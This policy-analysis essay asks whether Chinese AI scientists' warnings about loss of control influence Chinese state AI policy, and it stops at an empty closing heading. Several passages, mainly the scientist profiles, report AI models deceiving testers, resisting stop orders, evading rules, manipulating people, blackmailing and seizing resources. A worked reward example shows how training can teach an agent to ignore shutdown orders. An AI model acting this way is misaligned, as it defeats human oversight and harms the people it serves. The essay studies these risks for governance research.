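# Can Scientists' and Students' Beliefs About AI Risk Shape Chinese State Safety Policy?

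## What is being asked, and who makes AI safety policy in China?

Companies in China and the United States build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In both countries, some of the scientists behind the technology think it could one day lead to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and nobody can correct or stop it. Well-known Chinese computer scientists began to raise this danger in public around 2020. Since then, Chinese officials have put similar language into ministry guidance, a national safety framework and speeches by Xi Jinping, the country's president and head of the Chinese Communist Party. This sequence is fairly easy to document. It is harder to show that the scientists persuaded the officials, as the sequence suggests, or that they have affected what the Chinese state does.

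Chinese scientists have warned bluntly about the dangers of advanced AI. Matt Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) highlights a 2021 paper in which Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, and his co-authors argued that if an AI system began to improve itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people had prepared countermeasures. In 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that humans "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", one of several such remarks in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). On the official side, the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework dates from September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).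 In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control".

The order of events is less clear in detail. An expert committee attached to the science ministry called for AI to stay under human control as early as September 2021, the same year as Gao's paper and two years before the most prominent warnings. Its chair was Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University. In October 2023 Xue co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It is hard to say whether Xue was an outsider influencing the state or part of a state that was already worried. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is similarly hard to classify. Zeng co-led the report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator hosts,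 and the contributors include Xue, Huawei staff and government research institutes. ChatGPT also startled both scientists and officials when it appeared in late 2022, so it could explain much of the concern in both groups.

### Three links and four levels

Scientists' beliefs shape policy only if three things are true. Members of the technical elite (senior AI scientists, laboratory heads, technical founders, and the students at top universities who may succeed them) must believe that advanced AI is dangerous. That belief must reach people with the power to decide. And those people must do something they would not otherwise have done. A signed open letter is evidence of belief and a committee seat is evidence of access, but neither is much evidence of influence on decisions.

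An episode from autumn 2026 shows that official statements and policy advisers' beliefs can differ enough that neither can be safely inferred from the other. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed it as "fearmongering". Yet Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report that some influential members of China's AI policy community had privately voiced growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in a slowdown. The official anger was mostly about the essay's proposals for holding China back, so the episode does not clearly show leaders overruling their advisers.

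"Influence" also needs unpacking, because expert advice can change a little or a lot. Suppose, to invent a case, that a group of senior scientists fears that AI models will copy themselves onto outside servers. Their advice could make a difference at any of four levels:

- The agenda: the Party's leaders hold a study session on self-copying AI, a subject they had never discussed.
- The wording of documents: officials add "self-replication" to a published list of AI risks, and developers carry on as before.
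- The design of rules: the regulator makes developers test for self-copying before release and adopts the pass mark that the scientists proposed.
- Enforcement and spending: a leading Chinese company fails the test, the regulator holds its model back for three months while American rivals release theirs, and the state pays for a permanent testing laboratory.

Evidence from the last level is worth much more because holding back a national champion means giving up something the state's leaders badly want, whereas the state gives up almost nothing by adopting new wording.

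### Who decides

The Party holds real power in China, and state bodies work under it. Xi, the Politburo (roughly two dozen leaders, including a smaller Standing Committee) and the larger Central Committee are at the top. Party commissions, each under a senior leader, steer particular policy areas. The State Council is the government's cabinet and oversees the ministries. The table draws mainly on Sheehan's 2026 guide, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the turf wars and that parts of the guide's map are informed speculation. The column on aims is even less certain, since it relies on inferences from each body's job and record.

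| Body | Role in AI policy | What it mainly wants | Binding AI rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party centre (Xi, Politburo, Central Committee) | Sets direction and approves subjects for regulation | Political control, and national strength through technology | Its decisions bind officials but are not law |
| State Council | Issues the big development plans | Growth and wide use of AI | Can issue regulations; on AI it has mostly issued plans |
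| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet, data and AI | Control of online content; lately also protection against cyberattacks and misbehaving AI agents | Yes, as lead author |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy across ministries | Investment, computing power, rapid adoption | Yes, as a leading co-signatory since 2023 |
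| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Steers and funds research; advises the leadership | Scientific progress and less dependence on foreign technology | Little direct role since 2023 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Oversees industrial uses and supplies technical expertise | Competitive industry and workable standards | Yes, usually as co-signatory |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Runs foreign intelligence; helps test for cyber weaknesses | Protection from foreign spying and attack | Not a signatory of the early algorithm and deepfake rules |
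| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Drafts technical standards under the CAC | Requirements that companies can test against | Mostly recommended standards |

The balance among these bodies has shifted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), MOST led AI policy after the national AI plan of 2017, and the CAC was marginal. The CAC took over once the Party began to worry about algorithms and online content. After ChatGPT exposed China's lag behind the United States, the leadership quietly asked the NDRC to coordinate. MOST's expert committees had given scientists worried about AI a platform, but the ministry lost influence over domestic rules at about the time their warnings grew loudest. Since 2023, however, MOST has housed the office of the Party's science and technology commission, which should bring it closer to the top leaders. The CAC is also close to them, through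 a commission that Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes rule-making as a funnel with four layers. Real-world events create a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine how the problem is framed. Scholars, scientists, journalists and companies argue over remedies, and the bureaucracy writes some of those remedies into regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gets a subject approved at the top, borrows experts from other ministries' think tanks to help with the draft, and brings in other agencies to co-sign. As of 2023, Xi had set the direction but did not appear to be managing AI rules in detail.

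Scientists work in the third layer, alongside companies, other academics and journalists. The internet firm Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a bland replacement for "deepfakes", and the term ended up in the title of the 2022 rules. Academics and journalists who documented the plight of food delivery riders got protections for workers into the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. People outside government can therefore affect both the wording and the design of rules, but few will argue against the prevailing ideology, and nobody gets far with a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes.

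### From speech to framework

Chinese AI policy documents differ greatly in weight, so it is misleading to treat them all as "China's position." They range in political authority from leaders' speeches, through Party decisions, laws, regulations and standards, down to non-binding frameworks. Legal force follows a different order and is strongest for laws and regulations, in the middle of that range.

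Every official must take account of Xi's speeches, although they are not law. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China rated this among the most specific statements on safety mechanisms in any high-level document to that date. A Party decision carries the authority of the collective leadership. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI safety but did not specify its form. Articles in Party journals have no fixed level of authority. After *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a warning in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) noted that some may take it as the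 journal's own view and not a shift in policy.

Laws come from the National People's Congress, the legislature. China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would start preparing a draft, and in August 2026 a foreign ministry official was still talking of speeding up research into legislation. Lawmakers did add language on AI risk monitoring to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Most binding requirements come from regulations, in the loose sense that includes ministry rules. The main example is the CAC's August 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that companies whose public AI services could sway opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

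Standards contain the detail. The one for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, covers 31 kinds of risk. It is officially only "recommended", but companies can hardly avoid following it. The China Media Project, a research group, points out that every model on legal sale in China must first go through a CAC filing that applies these standards.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in 2024 and expanded in 2025, is not binding, but it matters because the committee uses it as a work plan. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that within four months of releasing the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing the second version, the committee was recruiting organisations to write a formal standard for grading risks.

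Official discussion of losing control of AI has appeared mostly at the two ends of this ladder, in speeches and in the framework. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the government's rules and guidance up to late 2025 and judged that these dealt mainly with content and security harms and much less with catastrophe. Joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 do list "operational loss of control" as a risk, which may be the start of a change.

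### One word for safety and security

All these texts use the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, offers a rule of thumb for telling the two apart: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings may do to the system. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers could see that the mission had changed, but both names are usually translated into Chinese with the same word. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants engineers to adopt a separate term, *anbao* (安保), for security. He says Chinese researchers know the difference but have to work it out from context each time.

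Translators differ on whether to use "security" or "safety". Zhang and colleagues translate the title of GB/T 45654 as "Basic Security Requirements", while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. According to CSET's summary, the standard aims primarily to stop AI systems from producing content the Party finds objectionable, though an English reader might expect from CSET's title a document about dangerous machines.

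For the Party, *anquan* also includes political security, meaning the stability of its own rule. The China Media Project notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first among the standard's 31 risks, and that developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In one sample set, advocacy of human rights is treated as a possible threat to state power. The word also has more ordinary uses. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project that covers risks such as data leaks and false answers.

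"Control" has the same problem. Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks they long meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. A model that resists shutdown and a model that criticises the Party could both count as uncontrolled. The two meanings overlap in the fear Sheehan and Singer describe, that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". An official who sincerely holds that fear may not be worried about the same thing as Yao or Zeng.

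Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. The Third Plenum's drafters mentioned AI *anquan* near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and dealt with online content elsewhere, so Sheehan concludes that they meant large-scale threats to the public. It is less clear which threats they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a later article in the *People's Daily* stressed the safety of large general-purpose models. A passage about AI copying itself or seizing resources is much better evidence of concern about AI escaping human control than repeated promises to keep AI *anquan*.

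## When can experts change what a state does?

Governments regularly consult experts but often don't change course. The best-known theory of when advice does make a difference comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas. In his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that leaders who face a new and technical problem often do not know what their country's interests are. They need someone to explain the problem, and whoever does so influences what the state wants. Haas called the people in this role an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, values, standards of proof and a policy aim.

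### From uncertainty to new interests

In an imagined group of AI scientists worried about loss of control, the four shared features might look like this:

- Values: they think it wrong for a few laboratories to take risks with everyone's safety.
- Causal beliefs: they think that training an AI system to pursue goals can also teach it to resist correction.
- Standards of proof: they agree on which laboratory experiments would count as evidence of this, and which would not.
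- A policy aim: they want governments to require tests before release.

Haas uses the combination of these four features to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups that want something from governments. Lobbies and social movements share values but not causal beliefs. Members of a profession share methods but may favour quite different policies. An epistemic community, unlike a lobby, would also withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its causal beliefs. By this definition China's AI scientists as a whole are not an epistemic community, though some smaller group of them may be. Few scholars apply the definition so strictly. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found some 638 works that cite Haas's essay and concluded that writers seldom check for the four features and more often apply the term to any group of experts giving advice.

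The process starts when leaders are uncertain, either because they lack information about the situation or because they lack the general knowledge to judge where different actions would lead. They may not realise this, and it often takes a crisis to make them ask for help. A crisis also leaves them with less to guide their decisions, because they can no longer tell which allies and strategies will keep them in power, and the bureaucracy's routines stop working. Experts then give their interpretation of what is causing the problem, how it connects to other problems, and who would gain or lose from each response. They can narrow the choice considerably just by persuading leaders that some options will not work.

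This influence may fade with the crisis unless the experts take posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies, where their view of the problem can become the official view. Eventually, the leaders' own goals may change. A government that saw powerful AI only as a prize might decide that a slower, more controllable technology served its interests better, which would be a bigger change than a concession to some worried scientists.

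Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, reduces the experts' role to spreading their views, gaining access to decision-makers and convincing them. Her example is health technology assessment, which weighs a treatment's benefits against its costs before public budgets pay for it. Polish specialists ran workshops for health officials, and some of them then gained influence inside the ministry. They convinced the minister that assessment would help with two urgent problems, complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of care. Czech specialists also campaigned for assessment, but their country did not set up a system for it.

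### Conditions for success

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) lists a dozen of the reasons researchers have proposed for why some groups of experts influence policy and others don't. The most useful for judging Chinese AI policy are agreement among the experts, their access to leaders, the leaders' own uncertainty, and cost.

Agreement among experts matters because leaders who hear contradictory advice can pick whatever suits them. Nineteenth-century scientists disagreed about whether microbes or foul air caused cholera, and governments adopted international sanitary guidelines only after the scientists had settled the question. But experts need not agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms control community was made up of several factions with common rivals. Experts are more deeply divided on AI,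 so a leader could get very different advice about its risks depending on whom they ask. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe one camp that fears human extinction, another that wants to speed AI up, and a third that thinks talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harms.

Access is most valuable early. In a study of acid rain policy in the European Union, summarised by Cross, Anthony Zito concluded that experts have the best chance of influencing policy when existing policy is unclear, a crisis has unsettled leaders and nobody yet knows what change will cost. Once the costs are clear, the people who would pay them start to organise against the change. Cost may also explain much of the difference between ozone and climate policy, since replacing a family of chemicals is far cheaper than replacing coal.

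Scholars disagree about how much uncertainty helps experts influence governments. Haas gives it a central role. Cross replies that governments are uncertain about nearly everything nearly all the time, and that more uncertainty does not reliably bring experts more influence. A crisis may lead officials to seek advice, but they tend to ask people they already trust. If Cross is right, a scientist's years of committee work before a crisis could matter more than a widely reported warning.

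### Objections and a restatement

In the same journal issue, the negotiation specialist James Sebenius objected that Haas had left out bargaining. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, Sebenius (1992) describes an epistemic community as a coalition of "believers" who need to recruit enough others to win. Knowledge helps them because it changes which deals the other parties would accept. For example, a ministry that learns that a hazard threatens its own factories may agree to a rule it would previously have blocked. This seems to add to Haas's theory rather than refute it, and Sebenius himself thinks the two approaches can be combined. The addition is important for China, where a scientist who has convinced one ministry still has to worry about the others that must sign the same AI rule.

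A more damaging objection is that governments choose experts who already agree with them. Dunlop distinguishes expert communities that form independently among researchers from those that officials assemble, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made. The European leaders who appointed the Delors Committee, for instance, had already settled on monetary union and wanted experts to work out how to achieve it. Haas replies that experts appointed for political reasons may still push policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind. Dunlop found some support for this in her research on growth hormones for livestock, where European Commission officials first used their experts for tactical reasons and later absorbed some of their outlook. So experts can still influence the officials who select them, but that selection makes agreement between a government and its advisers poor evidence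 of influence.

The theory's supporters also built it largely on successes. Haas's best-known case was a clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which scientists persuaded governments to cooperate in ways they otherwise would not have. Dunlop calls such cases extreme examples that show the limit of what experts can achieve. Zito admitted to deliberately choosing an easy test. The obvious remedy is to study failures alongside successes, as Löblová does with the Czechs and Poles. Haas similarly recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and looking at policy before and after the experts got involved, but researchers have cited the 1992 essay in which he gave this advice more often than they have followed it.

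Cross tried to rescue the theory by making it less absolute. In her version, a community's strength varies, depending largely on how cohesive it is. She would look at how its members were selected and trained, how often they meet (especially informally), whether they share professional norms, and whether they identify with one another. Diplomats, generals, officials and even clergy can qualify. Cross quotes two earlier scholars who held that the issue is "not where community members sit but instead what they say".

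Her emphasis on cohesion is a hypothesis, and it raises a problem because a group may be cohesive either because its members argued their way to a consensus or because someone removed the people who disagreed. The two groups could look equally cohesive from outside, but only the first group's agreement is good evidence about the problem it studies.

### Two rival accounts

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, gave timing a larger role. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews in Washington about health and transport, he described three largely separate streams: problems that need attention, proposals that specialists have been developing, and political events such as elections or changes in public mood. Occasionally the streams meet and a "window" opens briefly. A policy entrepreneur, who may be an academic, an official or a lobbyist,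 then pushes through a proposal that is already prepared. The proposal may have been held back for years until a disaster created the opportunity.

Leaders can also make a decision first and then look for experts to legitimize it. Haas noted that leaders may use statistics to justify waiting, and may blame their advisers if a policy goes wrong. Dunlop's work on hormones describes how experts in Europe and the United States read the same evidence in opposite ways, and each government justified its policy with its own experts' reading.

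All three accounts can fit the same public record, in which scientists give a warning, something alarming happens and the government acts. They differ over what would have happened without the scientists. On Haas's account, the government would have wanted something else. On Kingdon's, it would probably still have acted, but later or with a different remedy. If the advice was pure legitimation, the policy would have been the same whichever experts sat on the committee.

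### Does the theory fit a one-party state?

Most of the original studies dealt with Western governments or international negotiations, although Adler's study of arms control also covered a Soviet community. In an open society, experts whom the government ignores can go to newspapers, courts, opposition parties or the next government. Experts in China have few such alternatives. The Chinese experts who won protections for delivery riders asked for something that fitted the leadership's priorities.

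One-party rule could still make access more powerful. Zito found that the European Union has many places where experts can make their case, but also many where others can block it. In China, experts may have few ways to reach decision-makers but face fewer obstacles once they do. No opposition party or independent court can overturn a Politburo decision, so a scientist who convinces Xi Jinping does not, on paper, need to convince anyone else.

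Concentrated power seems to make expert influence less predictable, with bigger successes and more complete failures, and does not obviously increase it on average. A leader who can adopt an expert's idea quickly can drop it just as quickly. Ministries still bargain over the details of a rule even when a leader backs it, and local officials may enforce it half-heartedly.

The larger problem for Haas's theory is that Chinese scientists depend on the state. Haas assumes that experts' policy aims come from what they know. But in China the state funds most of the leading laboratories, helps decide who advances, and can end an official adviser's access at any time. Scientists in that position have good reason to say what they think leaders want to hear. They may play down the risk of losing control of AI while leaders want rapid growth, then emphasize it once Xi has mentioned it. Outsiders will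 struggle to tell whether these scientists have changed their minds or are protecting their careers.

Experts with access to leaders and strong official backing can make policy worse. The classic example is Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics and used Stalin's support to drive his opponents out of Soviet biology. Haas calls this a pathological case and says that social pressures eventually ended it, but Lysenko kept much of his power until the mid-1960s, decades after he began attacking geneticists.

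Cross argues that experts inside government can still think independently, and that their position may even help them. Her evidence includes senior European officers who, when instructions from their capitals would break a consensus, skip the meeting and have a deputy read the instructions out. A Chinese academician, a member of one of the country's two top scientific academies, seems very unlikely to treat an instruction from the Party centre this way. But an adviser can show milder independence by accepting the leadership's goal and arguing hard about the means, or by raising a danger before there is an official line on it. Haas's mechanism can therefore operate in China, but a researcher has to show that the experts formed their view independently, which Haas could more often take for granted.

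### Four tests of influence

Haas called his method for showing influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the experts and their beliefs, traces what they did, finds when they swayed decisions, works out which other outcomes were possible, and considers other explanations. The four tests of influence are a shorter version of this method, and each guards against a particular mistake.

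To show that experts changed a state's policy, we must establish that they held the view before officials did. There should also be a traceable route from the experts to the officials, because both may have reacted separately to the same event, as many people did to ChatGPT. Even where a route exists, the policy may have come from a foreign government or a company, so it should contain ideas distinctive of the experts. Finally, the state should have accepted a drawback it would otherwise have avoided, because leaders may have borrowed the experts' language only because doing so required nothing of them.

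The tests do not carry equal weight. Process tracing, a method for checking a causal explanation against detailed evidence from a single case, helps show why. Mahoney explains that its tests can help establish that a supposed cause occurred, that the outcome occurred, and that the first produced the second. The causal link is usually the hardest of these to establish. In a hoop test, an explanation fails if the evidence is missing, but finding the evidence proves little. According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, finding a "smoking gun", such as a suspect holding a recently fired gun, strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find one weakens the explanation without eliminating it. Evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out all the others is rare.

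| Test | Kind of evidence | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the experts' view come first? | Necessary | Influence is possible, but so are coincidence and legitimation | The experts did not originate the idea, if the dates are right |
| Is there a traceable route? | Necessary, but often hidden | The experts had a chance to persuade | A lot where records are open, much less where they are secret |
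| Does the policy carry content distinctive of the experts? | Close to decisive | Strong support, if nobody else was proposing the same thing | Weaker support; officials may have kept the aim and rewritten the details |
| Did the state accept a cost it would otherwise have avoided? | A measure of depth | The state was serious; it does not show who persuaded it | Any influence probably stopped at the agenda, the wording or a cheap rule |

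Several of these are harder to apply in China. A scientist may brief officials privately a year before publishing anything, so publication dates can put events in the wrong order. The phrase "loss of control" is weak evidence of Chinese scientists' influence, because Western researchers and companies use it too. A particular test procedure or numerical limit would be much better evidence. High spending on a policy does not by itself show that experts influenced it, since the Chinese state spends heavily on controlling online content and did not need computer scientists to persuade it.

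In an invented case, toxicologists in a one-party state pass all four tests. They publish evidence that a pesticide damages children's nerves when residues in food exceed 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. The international limit is 1.0. A year later they send the health minister a confidential report, and the minister puts two of them on a drafting panel. The resulting rule sets the limit at 0.3, and the regulator closes a profitable state-owned factory with 4,000 workers.

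Some changes to the story would weaken it as evidence more than others. If an old cabinet minute showed that the minister had chosen the 0.3 limit before the toxicologists began their work, that work would look like a justification for a decision already made. If the rule had copied the international limit, the toxicologists might still have put pesticides on the agenda, but there would be little reason to credit them with the rule's design. If the factory had been about to go bankrupt, closing it would be very weak evidence of the state's resolve.

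Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the toxicologists shaped the rule. If they did, the chance of finding their unusual limit in it might be 60%, since officials could have softened the figure. If they did not, the chance might be 5%. Finding the limit would then raise the investigator's confidence to about 92%, and not finding it would lower it to about 30%. The order of events is weaker evidence for influence but stronger evidence against it. Experts who shaped a rule will almost always have spoken first, say 98% of the time, but experts who had no effect might also have spoken first 60% of the time. Starting again from 50%, learning that the toxicologists spoke first would raise confidence only to about 62%, while learning that they did not would lower it to about 5%.

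Even if the case for the toxicologists' influence passed every test, they might not be the only cause. Collier (2011), in an addendum written in 2019, notes that rival explanations can sometimes both be true. A mass poisoning might have given the minister a reason to act that week, the toxicologists might have supplied the limit, and the minister might have quoted them on television to calm the public.

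## What do leading Chinese AI scientists believe about the risks?

Several of China's most senior AI scientists believe that advanced AI could escape human control, perhaps with fatal results for humanity. Their view is not a scientific consensus like the one on global warming. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) describes the Chinese scholars who fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, as an "influential minority". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to "a small group" of scientists in the late 2010s. Neither source measures how many scientists hold these views. Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "existential risk" and kept statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, so their sample leaves out scientists who are not worried.

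### Eight prominent voices

The eight men below have all warned about AI in public, but they fear different things and want different responses.

| Name | Main post | What he fears | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI | Models that deceive people | No superintelligence until it is safe |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | A technology as dangerous as nuclear power | The same |
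| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Superintelligence with no reason to protect people | Slower development, and AI with its own moral sense |
| Xue Lan | Technology policy scholar at Tsinghua | Loss of control under weak, scattered rules | Better international coordination |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University professor; chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Machines that outperform people at everything by about 2045 | Faster work on defences |
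| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety research falling behind | Equal progress on safety and capability |
| Zhang Bo | Academician at Tsinghua | Systems that nobody can explain or fully control | Strict evaluation and legal limits |
| Fang Binxing | Academician at Guangzhou University | AI agents that exceed their authority | Four prohibitions on what agents may do |

Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In June 2025 he warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, which campaigns on AI risk. Developers judge a model's safety largely by testing it, so a model that could fool its testers would defeat the main safeguard. Zhang Ya-Qin said in 2023 that, if humanity had had the choice, it might have been best never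 to discover uranium and radium, and that every technology resembles nuclear technology in this respect. He seems to regret that AI can't be undiscovered rather than expect to stop it.

Zeng has set out the fullest argument. In a February 2026 interview, excerpted in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said that if a superintelligence's goals differed slightly from human values, its abilities would magnify the difference, perhaps catastrophically. Developers now shape a model's behaviour mainly through human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this to fail with a superintelligence because people would not understand many of its thoughts and actions. He would like AI to develop empathy and moral intuition of its own, and thinks it better to slow down than to rush into an irreversible situation.

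He has no method for producing such an AI. In April 2026 he told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. His ideal is also hard to reconcile with the Party's wish for controllable technology, because an AI with its own conscience might refuse its owner's orders.

Xue is a policy scholar, so his concern is weaker evidence of what computer scientists think. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Hinton and Bengio warning that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. On the panel with Sanders, Xue talked about institutions and complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI are "fragmented". Philosophers have joined the discussion too. In July 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) released a report on the ethics of superintelligence by a team under Yang Qingfeng of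 Fudan University's philosophy school.

Huang has been thinking about AI risk for longer than most. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three of the eight, he wrote in 2015 that machines could surpass the human brain. He hoped they would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that humanity might meet "angels or devils". He co-wrote Gao Wen's 2021 paper on catastrophic self-improvement, so that paper and Huang's warnings are not independent evidence of concern. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, arguing that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Despite his concern, the Beijing Academy of AI has produced little safety research.

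Zhou came to the subject later but has put more resources into it. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. The idea is hard to apply because no common unit exists for measuring both. Still, his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Zhang Bo, who helped found Chinese AI research in the 1970s, is more worried about present risks. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines rivalled human intelligence, but had already lost it while they were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody can fully explain or predict what neural networks do, and he pointed to deepfake fraud and biased algorithms as existing harms. He also thinks that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is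 chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

### Does a dangerous AI need a mind?

Several of these scientists connect the danger to consciousness. Huang's 2021 paper lists the "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one of three sources of risk, Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and Zeng thinks a superintelligence may become self-aware. Zhang Bo may be using "consciousness" loosely to mean having long-term goals and being able to plan. Taken literally, this view makes precautions easy to postpone, because an official could reasonably ask for signs of consciousness before paying for them.

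Fang is a network security expert whom many Chinese internet users know as the father of the Great Firewall, China's online censorship system. In a speech on 20 November 2026, reported by Xiao (肖, 2026) in *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How should we draw boundaries for AI agents?"), he said that AI can be dangerous even though there is no evidence that it is conscious. He argued that an agent that plans for itself may come to prioritize its goal over its constraints. It will then treat human intervention as an obstacle to the task, and may evade rules, manipulate people or seize resources. As evidence, he cited OpenAI agents that had broken out of their limits and experiments in which AI agents blackmailed people.

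An agent doesn't need feelings to learn to ignore an order to stop. Suppose training gives it 10 points for finishing a job and takes away 4 if it ignores such an order. Stopping earns nothing, while ignoring the order and finishing earns 6, so training will tend to produce an agent that ignores the order. Raising the penalty to 12 wouldn't fix this if the trainers caught only half of all violations, because the average penalty would be 6 and ignoring the order would still earn 4 on average.

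Fang blames reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for results. He contrasts it with older training methods, which he thinks hold a model to a standard process. The contrast is rather too neat, since developers can also reward an agent for following rules, but it identifies a real problem with rewarding results that nobody has checked closely. His remedy is to let agents do useful things while forbidding the step that would put them beyond human control:

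- An AI may plan for itself, but may not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but may not approve its own upgrades.
- It may use resources, but may not build a self-sustaining cycle of expansion.
- It may use tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

The last of these is the easiest to enforce, because engineers already control what software may access. The ban on rewriting goals is much harder to enforce, because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. The rule on upgrades would work only if the human approvers understood what they were approving. Even so, Fang's position has become more practical. In a 2020 passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, he imagined AI systems that would harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In his 2026 account, a system could cause harm just because one of its goals was badly weighted.

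### What the signatories signed

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed it, as did Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. Two signatories worked for Chinese technology companies: Qin Hongwei, a research director at SenseTime, and Zhang Hongyi, a research scientist at ByteDance.

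The signatories committed themselves to very little. The statement contains no proposal for a rule, budget or delay, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it while building ever more powerful models. A signature is fair evidence that someone took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023, but it doesn't show what that person wanted the Chinese government to do.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published that October, goes much further and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The organiser, the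 Future of Life Institute, soon collected almost 65,000 signatures.

Zhang Ya-Qin went from endorsing a priority to endorsing a ban in a little over two years. But the 2025 text does not require signatories to stop any of their own work, including building today's models, and it does not say who would enforce the ban or how to recognise a project that was about to produce superintelligence. Huang's change of emphasis after the 2023 pause letter is another reason not to treat a signature as a lasting policy position.

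### Sceptics and builders

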